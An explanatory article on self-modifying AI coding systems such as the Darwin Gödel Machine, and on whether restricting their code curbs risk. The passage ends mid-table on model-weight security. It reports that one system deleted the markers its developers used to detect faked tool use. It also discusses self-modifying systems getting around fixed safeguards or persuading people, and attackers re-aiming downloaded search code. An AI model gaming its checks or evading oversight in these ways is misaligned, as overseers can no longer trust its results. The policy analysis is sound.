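# Does Restricting the Distribution of Self-Modifying AI Code Reduce Risk or Displace Development?

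## What is self-modifying AI code, and what does restricting its distribution mean?

Self-modifying AI code is software that changes its own program, including the parts that decide how it makes later changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that programs that alter their own instructions while running have a long history in computing. Just-in-time compilers use this technique to make software faster. In the AI version, a large language model rewrites the program that gives it its tools and instructions. The improved program may then make better changes to itself. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building better AI systems, which go on to do the same.

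Some researchers argue that developers should not share self-modifying AI code freely. Withholding it could slow down people who would misuse it and give safety researchers more time. But the code might leak, other people might write their own version, or the work might move to firms and countries that are less careful. Outsiders would also lose the chance to find faults in it. Whether restriction reduces the danger or mostly changes who builds the code and where depends a good deal on what a copy lets its holder do, which is easiest to see in a real system.

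### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Later researchers in this field often compare their work with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI released in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test of each change after it is made.

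In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) split an AI agent into two parts, written $\mathcal{A} = (\theta, \Sigma)$. $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that hold what it has learned. $\Sigma$ is the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Some papers call the scaffold a harness; *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory, skill libraries and orchestration code among its contents. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites $\Sigma$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

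A run starts with one coding agent. It has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. This agent goes into an archive, and so does every working descendant. In each round the program picks a parent from the archive by lottery, and the weight of agent $i$ in the lottery is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Four children bring that down to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20 percent of the tasks gets about 0.05, so its turn still comes now and then. The designers wanted this. In their main run, the line of descent that ended in the best agent passed twice through an agent that scored worse than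 its parent.

The self-edit begins with a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then proposes one improvement as a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file for a feature or fix. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then carries out that request on its own codebase, producing a child agent. Some of these edits let an agent view a file by line range or replace a single string instead of the whole file. Others made it try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

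Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks for testing: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Testing was expensive, so they did it in stages. On SWE-bench, a child first tried 10 tasks, then 50 more if it showed that it could still edit code. Only a child that solved over 40 percent of those 60 and ranked in the top two of the archive went on to the full 200.

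The program archives every child that compiles and can still edit a codebase, however low its score, and discards the rest, because only an agent that can do both can modify itself again. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the children could edit code at this basic level.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The gain was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, so some of the improvement was probably specific to those tasks.

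To measure how much of this gain came from self-improvement, the researchers also ran versions with one component removed. Without the archive, each working agent replaced its parent, and the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0 percent. With the archive, but with the original agent making every edit, it reached 39.0 percent. Search with an editor that never improved therefore accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained, and self-improvement for the other 11. Those 11 points may overstate the contribution of self-improvement, since the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each reduced version cost about $10,000.

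The model's weights, the rules for the archive and the lottery, the benchmark and its scoring all stayed fixed throughout. Keeping the scoring out of the program's reach was sensible, because in a side experiment reported in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the program deleted the markers that its developers used to detect faked tool use. The diagnosis step was also fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) regard that step as the bottleneck, and their successor system puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one editable program. On Polyglot, the new system does about as well as the original, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark. It does better than the original outside coding. When the task was to predict which papers a conference would accept, the original system scored zero without hand adjustment and the new one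 reached 71 percent, though part of that gain came from learning the required output format. Even in the new system, the program cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the model or the budget, and Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a test: self-improvement is recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes because each new agent does its own editing, although the rules of the search around it never change.

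### The Mendel Gödel Machine and its contemporaries

By August 2026, researchers had developed the design further. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, whose code is also public, changed how parents are chosen, favoring agents whose descendants do well over those that merely score well themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept that rule but changed the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems showed the editor one attempt at one task, usually a failed one. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it the same agent's attempts at two different tasks, which helps distinguish a persistent weakness from a one-off failure. Alternatively, it can show another agent's attempt at the same task. The failing agent must then work out what the other agent did differently and build its own version rather than copy the code.

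Liu and colleagues ran these experiments on eight Nvidia H100 chips using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it. On 60 tasks from Polyglot, the score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent in about 40 hours, while the Huxley version reached 77.9 percent with the same number of tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for Huxley. That five-point lead is a difference of three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many times they could repeat them. They also note that public benchmark problems may overlap with the model's training data.

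A published scaffold can become more capable after release as the models it runs on improve. The 2025 system finished at 50 percent on SWE-bench with a leading commercial model of its day, while the 2026 system started at 68.3 percent with a model that runs on a single server. The comparison is rough because the task samples and starting scaffolds differ, but better models probably account for more of the difference than better self-modification does. In a November 2026 comparison by Ren and colleagues on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine's search method raised an agent's score from 60.0 to 86.7 percent. The underlying model must have been much stronger than the one the method used in 2025.

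Despite the headline numbers, it is still unclear how much self-editing adds in general. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran each method twelve times and scored the results on tasks not used in the search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, the Huxley method of choosing parents raised the score from 57.4 to 64.0 percent, and their own method reached 65.2 percent. Just taking the best of 96 early edits gave 60.6 percent. These gains are real but modest. *Dalek* (2026) relays a more skeptical finding by Wang and colleagues that, at equal budgets, automatically rewriting the scaffold does not consistently beat the much simpler method of giving the model more computation on each problem. These results complicate the view that scaffold code is dangerous in itself, although they concern systems that leave the weights unchanged.

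### What a copy contains

The public *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository contains the initial agent, its tools and prompts, the testing code and the outer search loop, which a user starts with a single command. The developers have also posted the model output logs from their experiments. The repository does not include a model, so the setup instructions require keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid services. Without those keys, the system cannot diagnose the agent's failures or edit its code. A copy of the scaffold alone is therefore incomplete, and the companies that sell model access keep some control over its use because they can refuse or cancel an account.

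That control has a limit. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a scaffold of the same family, ran on downloaded weights, so a user with suitable hardware could presumably run the program without the keys by switching it to an open-weight model.

Receiving the search program also differs from receiving the agent it found. Someone with a finished agent can skip the search and its $22,000 cost, provided that the improvements carry over to the model they have. Sometimes they do carry over. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent that the 2025 system had evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 percent for the original scaffold. The Mendel scaffold, evolved on the Qwen model, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0 to 75.0 percent. In other cases, almost none of the improvement carried over. When the 2025 agent evolved for Polyglot was moved from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet,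 it scored 36.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the original scaffold.

Besides the scaffold, a developer can share or keep the weights, the training code (the programs that produce the weights), the research ideas, and computing power, which a cloud company or a state can provide or deny.

| What the recipient gets | What it lets them do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Run the agent or the search with any suitable model; reuse improvements already found | A model, and hardware or paid access to run it |
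| Weights | Run the model without anyone's permission, retrain it, attach any scaffold | Hardware; a scaffold; the means to build a successor from scratch |
| Training code | Repeat or alter the process that produces a model | Training data, a great deal of computing power, practical know-how |
| Research ideas | Write an equivalent system | Working code, a model, and time for failed attempts |
| Computing power | Run or train whatever they already have | Everything else |

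The parts are more useful in combination. *Evo²* (2026) describes a system that changes both its weights and its scaffold. It solved 82.1 percent of held-out Polyglot tasks, compared with 62.6 percent for the strongest competing method. With proprietary models, the weights had to stay fixed and only the scaffold could evolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models, but leaves this for future work because training is computationally intensive. Recursive self-improvement that includes training new models requires training code and large amounts of computing power, and the public repository provides neither.

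The computing power needed for scaffold work is falling. Most of it goes to testing each new agent on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues removed those tests from the loop. Their system writes several changes to the same parent, compares the resulting code and merges the compatible parts, with only basic checks that the program still runs. It reached 85.6 percent on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7 percent, in roughly a ninth of the time.

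### Forms of restriction

A restriction here means any rule or choice by a developer or government that limits who receives the code or the weights. The main forms are listed below.

- Withholding: the developer gives no copy to anyone outside.
- Staged release: the developer starts with a small group or a weaker version, and widens access as it learns what people do with it.
- Structured access: people use or study the system under controlled conditions without receiving a copy.
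- Licensing: recipients get a copy or a permit on legal conditions, such as a ban on certain uses or on passing it along.
- Export control: a government forbids anyone to send the item to certain countries, firms or people without its permission.

Forms of restriction differ in how much delay they cause and what drawbacks they have, and a developer can apply different ones to different parts of the same system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold is public, for example, but the models it calls are under structured access, meaning that users send requests to OpenAI and Anthropic without holding the weights. The scaffold's release also had conditions. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues said they would leave out any components that grant elevated access to a computer system and would have the code run in an isolated environment by default. A description of a restriction therefore has to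 specify which parts of the system it covers and whom it applies to.

### Leakage, reinvention, displacement and the exclusivity period

Leakage is the escape of restricted code, weights or capabilities through theft, accident, insiders or distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the same abilities. It can transfer a capability out of a company without anyone copying the company's files.

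Independent reinvention occurs when people who never received the original code build an equivalent system. They may have read a paper about it or only heard that it works. Withholding the scaffold while publishing the method guards against copying but still allows reinvention.

Displacement is the movement of development or use to other firms, states or jurisdictions because of a restriction. For example, a laboratory abroad might take up work because a rule shut down a project elsewhere, or hire the people who lost their jobs there. If the laboratory would have built the system anyway, its work is reinvention, not displacement. The displacement rate is the share of the prevented development that reappears elsewhere. If a rule stops ten projects and four of equal size start up in another country as a result, the rate is 40 percent. Nobody observes the projects that did not happen, so any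 such figure rests on a guess about what people would have done without the rule.

The exclusivity period is the time between the creation of restricted code and the moment others hold it or an equivalent. Whichever comes first, a leak or a reinvention, ends it:

$$E = \min(t_{\text{leak}},\, t_{\text{reinvention}}) - t_{\text{creation}}$$

Better security can delay a leak, but it doesn't stop rivals from developing similar code themselves. If rivals are six months behind, even perfect security gives a developer at most six months of exclusive access, unless something also slows the rivals. The developer may not know when that period has ended, because a theft can go undetected and a rival may keep its own version secret.

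## Why might withholding the code reduce risk?

Withholding code can reduce risk even if the developer has exclusive access only briefly, as long as someone makes good use of the time or the delay keeps the code from people who would do harm with it. Some arguments for restriction concern what a recipient could do with a copy, while others concern how a release changes the behavior of the developer's rivals.

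### A release is permanent

A developer that withholds its code can still publish it later, but it cannot take back code it has already published. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, made this point in March 2024 comments to the US Department of Commerce on open-weight models. MIRI (2024) argued that once the weights are released, anyone can use them, including malicious or careless people.

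The permanence of a release matters most if the developer discovers a danger afterward. One reason to expect such discoveries, according to MIRI, is that people keep finding new prompts, scaffolds and forms of further training that make models more capable, by amounts that are hard to predict. For example, the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold greatly improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score without changing its weights. A safety test of that model with its original scaffold would have measured a weaker system than the one people can now assemble.

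A developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy or cut off its user. Anyone with the weights can also remove, at little cost, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. MIRI mentions two lines of research that might restore some control. Hardware-specific models would run only on particular chips, so leaked weights would be useless elsewhere. "Self-destructing" models would resist retraining for specified harmful tasks, though this would not help if the model already had the dangerous ability at release. Neither idea would give a developer much control over a scaffold, because a scaffold is ordinary source code that its recipient can read and edit.

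Keeping the option to release the code later is valuable only while no one else has the code. Waiting also limits outside research, as MIRI acknowledges. In its submission, MIRI judged that the AI systems of early 2024 probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it counted outsiders' ability to study them as a reason to make them more open. For more capable future models, it wanted investment in ways for researchers to do the same work without receiving the weights. MIRI's assessment of the early 2024 systems is now more than two years old and does not apply to the models of late 2026.

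### Anyone with a copy can change its goals

A developer might hope to publish self-modifying code whose goals stay fixed through every rewrite. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who favors open development, has worked on this problem for years. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) proposes a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. It offers "an informal but careful argument" that the system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence.

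Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, a blog post, describes the parts of what appears to be an early version:

- The Goal Evaluator sits outside the system and scores each possible future world by how well it fulfills the goal.
- The Searcher looks for new programs.
- The Predictor estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to a given future world.
- The Tester checks candidate Predictors against records of the past.
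- The Metaprogram uses the other parts to choose which program runs the system.

The Metaprogram picks the program with the highest expected score. In symbols,

$$P^* = \arg\max_P \sum_W \Pr(W \mid P)\, G(W)$$

where $P$ is a candidate program, $W$ a possible future world, $\Pr(W \mid P)$ the Predictor's estimate and $G(W)$ the Goal Evaluator's score. The system can keep replacing its Searcher, its Predictor and its operating program with better ones. The Tester and the Metaprogram stay fixed, and the goal itself includes preserving the whole arrangement, so a program that would dismantle it gets a low score.

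The goal therefore enters the calculation only through $G$. Suppose the possible outcomes are a repaired computer network and a breached one. Program A leads to the repaired network 90 percent of the time, and program B leads to the breached one 80 percent of the time. An evaluator that scores the repaired network 1 and the breached one 0 rates A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, so the system runs A. If someone swaps the two scores, the ratings become 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B, and the system runs B, with the Searcher and the Predictor working as well as before.

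Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the system would maintain its architecture while pursuing its goal, if the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He had begun a proof but not finished it. Even a finished proof would cover only systems that meet those conditions, and someone who edits the evaluator in a downloaded copy violates the first. The altered copy might then keep its new goal as reliably as the original kept the old one, because the new goal can also include preserving the architecture.

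In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benchmark and its scoring fill the role of the Goal Evaluator. The program can't change them, but anyone who downloads the repository can. A user who replaced the programming tasks with tests of breaking into computers would get a search that favors agents good at it. Users can also change the isolated environment in which the code runs by default.

People can put almost any software to bad use, but self-modification lets the software make more progress toward a new goal with less work from the person who chose it. How much more depends on how well self-modification works, and the more careful comparisons have found modest gains so far.

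Goertzel no longer trusts fixed components for systems at or above human level. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) argues that the adaptable parts of such a system would often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system might persuade or bribe people to change the parts it cannot change itself. If he is right, withholding the code protects against other people's alterations, but the developer's own copy could still get around its fixed components.

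Goertzel more recently proposed making goals harder to remove. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he writes that the goal in most present systems is a separate piece, such as a line in a prompt or a reward function, and that someone could replace it with its opposite without changing the rest. He wants systems whose memories and habits contain enough information to rebuild a damaged goal. He would measure this by copying a system into a sandbox, deleting parts of the goal and timing the recovery. At the time of writing, he had worked out the theory but had not yet run the experiments.

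Such a goal might survive an accident or a clumsy edit, but probably not a determined attack by someone who has the code. According to Goertzel's own analysis, one oversized change can destroy even a goal that repairs itself perfectly if no checkpoint vets changes first, and an adversary can also defeat the repair process by depriving it of resources. Whoever runs the copy controls the checkpoint and the resources, and could use the same sandbox tests to find out how much damage would destroy the goal.

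People who never obtain the files can create a similar danger. *ARCHES*, a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, lists involuntary deployment, in which a system is used although its own developers consider it unsafe, among the routes to catastrophe. This can happen through theft. An unauthorized reimplementation would have much the same effect, and it could be more dangerous than a faithful copy, because people who rebuild a self-improving system from a description can tell from its scores whether the search works but have no similar way to tell whether they misunderstood or left out a safeguard.

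Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, admit that terrorists or other malevolent groups could fork an open project, starting their own version from its code, and make something terribly destructive. They still think open development is probably preferable, though they call this an intuition. One of their nine recommendations is that the early stages of recursive self-improvement should happen slowly and with a lot of human involvement. They can follow that advice in their own project, but they cannot make the owner of a fork do so.

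### A smaller lead leaves less time for safety work

Publication also affects people who would never alter the goals, because it reduces the leading developer's lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if developers promptly published their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More groups would then be close to the front when someone is about to build a system far more capable than people.

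A close race makes it harder for a developer to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagines a developer that has a working system but needs another six months to develop and test a way to control it. With an eight-month lead, the developer can do that work and still be first, but with a two-month lead, it must skip the work or fall behind a rival that may be less careful. A longer lead also makes it easier to use safety measures that make a system less effective. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead.

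Bostrom (2016), in an earlier version with the same title, uses a small model to show why secrecy favors large groups. Suppose a system requires $k$ key ideas and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of $r$ per year. After $y$ years, a lone researcher has a particular idea with probability $p = 1-e^{-ry}$ and all $k$ ideas with probability $p^k$. For a team of $n$ people who share ideas only among themselves, these probabilities are $q = 1-e^{-rny}$ and $q^k$, so the team is $(q/p)^k$ times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher. For ten people, three ideas and $ry = 0.1$, that ratio is about 290.

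If everyone publishes and the winner is whoever adds the last missing idea, Bostrom expects a group's chances to be roughly proportional to its size, so a team of ten would be about ten times as likely to win as a lone researcher. He calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it ignores computing power, which favors large organizations whether or not they share code. But it shows how publication can bring small groups into a race that secrecy would have kept them out of.

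Openness may also speed up AI development. Bostrom argues that safety researchers already publish most of their work, so general openness would help them less than it would help people trying to make AI more capable. He considers the speedup a weaker effect than the narrowing of the race, because he expects a little more openness to change the pace of development only modestly.

Bostrom favors sharing safety techniques, which seems to him "unambiguously good" as long as it does not give away too much else. He also favors openness about a project's goals, values and governance, because rivals who expect to benefit from someone else's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but may make competitors race harder. A developer could follow this advice for a self-modifying system by publishing its evaluation methods, its safeguards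 and an account of what it can do, while keeping the search code private.

For source code and scientific ideas, Bostrom's answer depends on timing. If the systems that need careful control are still far off, whatever developers publish today will have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. This exception covers the public scaffolds of 2025 and 2026 only if such systems are still many years away, which researchers dispute. Bostrom also points out that a developer who plans to stop sharing later loses one of the main benefits of openness, because rivals cannot rely on a promise the developer can withdraw. In the 2016 version, he adds that if opening a closed project is easier than closing an open one, a project that starts open may lose a valuable option.

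A lead in AI development reduces risk only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Bostrom expects most groups to think they are unusually altruistic and careful, whether or not they are, which makes the argument for withholding code convenient for any company that wants secrecy for commercial reasons. He also grants that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. Formal models of AI races allow for different levels of caution among competitors, but someone still has to estimate those levels.

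Goertzel and Pitt put more weight on this problem. They distrust any elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, even if its members are saints. A closed group can lose control of its own project if someone subverts its leadership, an outside party uses force, or a member defects for money or power. They also expect an open project to receive better criticism of its code. They think government bans would fail or push the work to less scrupulous countries.

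MIRI argues that companies should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on people who have not consented, and that competition may lead companies to neglect safety. It wants government to prevent releases that are against the public interest, rather than asking the public to trust developers.

Both sides doubt that anyone can guarantee the safety of advanced AI, but they draw opposite conclusions. MIRI would hold back powerful systems until developers can show with scientific rigor that they are safe. Goertzel and Pitt want open projects to move sooner, before computing infrastructure becomes so plentiful that groups with little interest in ethics can build AGI by brute force. They also think that ethical theory has to develop alongside working systems. Much of the disagreement is about what extra time would achieve. Delay is more valuable if safety research can progress before the relevant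 systems exist than if it mostly depends on having those systems to study. Even in the second case, Bostrom's six-month pause would be useful because it comes after the system exists.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Several groups may hold equivalent code, and any one of them can make it public even if the others withhold theirs. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

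Suppose that $N$ groups hold the code and that its release would do more harm than good. Each group judges the matter separately and has a probability $e$ of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

If each group has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 5 percent with one group, 40 percent with ten, and 79 percent with thirty. This happens without any group being reckless or malicious, because the group that errs most in favor of publishing determines whether the code is released.

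The real figure would be lower if the groups made the same mistakes, as they might if they read the same papers and talked to each other. It would be higher if some groups also gained money or reputation from publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should follow a principle of conformity, giving weight to the decisions of others who have the same information and have chosen to hold back. For instance, a group might agree in advance to publish only if most of the others consider it wise.

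This argument gives a developer little reason to withhold its code alone, because doing so achieves nothing once another group publishes an equivalent. It supports coordination among developers or a rule that binds them all. But such a rule can cause the opposite error, blocking a release that would be beneficial. If ten groups must all consent to such a release, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it about 40 percent of the time. A majority vote makes both errors much less likely, as long as the groups judge independently.

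### Attackers, defenders and added harm

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws, and many favor doing so. In a 2020 paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether that attitude suits AI research. They argue that publication helps attackers more when they did not already have the knowledge, would not soon have found it themselves, and have the skill to apply it. It helps defenders more when a good countermeasure exists and they can put it in place widely.

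Software flaws often meet the conditions that favor defenders. Once a vendor knows about a flaw, it can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Misuse of AI may have no equivalent to a patch. A warning that language models can write convincing fraudulent letters does not stop people from believing them, and changing how banks or voters behave can take years.

Defenders could use self-modifying coding agents to find and repair faults in their own software, and attackers could use them to find faults to exploit. Which side gains more depends partly on how quickly people install the repairs. An altered Goal Evaluator is harder to fix, because the original developer's patches will not reach a copy whose owner does not want them.

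Goertzel and Pitt observed in 2012 that terrorist groups made little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already in public. They thought the reason was social, since the people who join such groups can rarely turn new research into working systems. They also said nobody could estimate how far this protection extends. It is probably weaker for self-modifying code than for a chemistry textbook, because the agents do much of the programming. Someone still has to pay for the search and write tests that reward the harmful ability.

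Criminals use freely available models. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold in criminal forums and apparently built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. When SlashNext tested it, it wrote a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. This doesn't show that the model added harm, which would require comparing the resulting fraud with what the same criminals would have achieved by writing the emails themselves or using another model.

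Attackers also use closed systems. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but it allowed Anthropic to detect the activity and ban the accounts, which nobody could have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own machines. So a restriction may prevent only the harm that attackers would have gone on to do after the company banned them.

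Neither report describes attackers using self-modifying code, so neither measures how much harm publishing it adds. On that question, the case for restriction still depends on the arguments about altered goals and shorter leads.

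## How does withheld code get out?

Withholding code has these benefits only while the developer keeps it private. Since 2023, AI companies have lost control of source code, technical documents and model weights through packaging mistakes, employees and early users. Competitors have also copied abilities from models whose files they never obtained. The best-documented cases involve a scaffold, weights, training infrastructure and research ideas, which are parts of a self-improving system, but they do not involve systems built to improve themselves.

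### Accident: the Claude Code exposure

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, the coding agent that the espionage group had misused the year before. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry where programmers download software. Companies that want to keep their source code private usually run it through a bundler first, which scrambles it so that computers can run it but people can barely read it. Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. According to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026), the map was 59.8 megabytes. Anyone who opened it could recover about 512,000 lines of code.

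Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, had posted a download link on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time. Within hours, thousands of developers were studying copies on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic soon removed the package, but by then, according to *Inside Claude Code*, people had forked the code more than 40,000 times.

The company then sent GitHub a copyright notice listing one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. Ars Technica reported that GitHub took down a network of 8,100 repositories, because the company had alleged in the notice that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent. Many were legitimate forks of a repository that Anthropic had made public, and GitHub had to restore them, so the figure of 8,100 is not a count of leaked copies. Nobody knows how many people saved the code on their own machines, where a notice to GitHub has no effect.

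Rewrites also appeared quickly. The developer of *Claw Code* used AI coding tools to produce a Python version with the same architecture, and a Rust version followed. Its project page, *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, claims 50,000 GitHub stars within two hours of publication, though a star is a bookmark and does not show that anyone ran the program. The developer calls the Python version a "clean-room" rewrite, but in a strict clean room, the people who write the new program never see the old one. This project began with someone reading the original's structure, so it is a product of the leak rather than an independent reinvention. Copyright generally protects a program's text more than its design, so a rewrite is harder to remove than a copy.

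The leaked code was Claude Code's scaffold, which sets some of the limits on the model's behavior. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that at least some of the product's abilities come from this software, not the underlying model. The files showed competitors how Anthropic built the software. They also contained evidence of an unreleased model and, according to the security researcher Roy Paz, details of internal systems that might help people get around safeguards.

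The Claude Code leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Claude Code's scaffold is the same kind of component that the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites, although Claude Code does not search for better versions of itself. A similar mistake with a private self-modifying scaffold would give outsiders the whole system except the model.

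Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that nobody had broken into its systems. It had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Even without the source map, every customer had the program in scrambled form, and scrambling only makes code tedious to read. A developer that wants to keep a scaffold secret has to run it on its own servers.

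### Insiders and early users

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents that his job allowed him to open. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

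The documents described Google's infrastructure for training large models, including its custom AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. Ding took knowledge about this infrastructure but no model weights. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. A document he circulated for his own company, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

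In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the thief know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. In the ruling excerpted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from what he had stolen.

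The case therefore proves a theft, but it is weak evidence about what a thief can do with such documents. Ding's lawyer told the jury in closing arguments that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This is a defense claim, but the evidence that prosecutors publicized about Ding's company consists of plans and investor pitches, with no finished supercomputer. Such documents are useful mainly to people who also have chips, money and engineers.

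On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what Ding had done. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Such penalties may deter other employees, but they do not make the stolen information secret again.

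Ding's lawyers also argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) recounts. The jury did not accept this as a defense. As a description of a large company it is plausible, and wide access makes a leak much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the material in any year. If $n$ people have access for $t$ years and act independently, the chance of at least one theft is

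$$1-(1-0.0001)^{nt}$$

If each person with access has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the code each year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 39 percent with 1,000 people and 2.5 percent with 50. Cutting access therefore makes a leak less likely, but it may exclude the people who would have improved the system or found its faults.

Weights have leaked through people the developer trusted with them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread over a file-sharing network. Within days, a programmer had published software for running the smaller models on a laptop. Meta had intended a staged release, but it had given its first users complete copies, so any one of them could end the restriction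 by sharing the weights. That July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. In both cases the developer had already let the weights leave its computers, so structured access would have prevented these particular leaks.

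### Intrusion

An outside attacker has to get past a developer's defenses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, rates those defenses on a five-level scale. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights. RAND also roughly estimated the effort each kind of attacker might put into a single operation.

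| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
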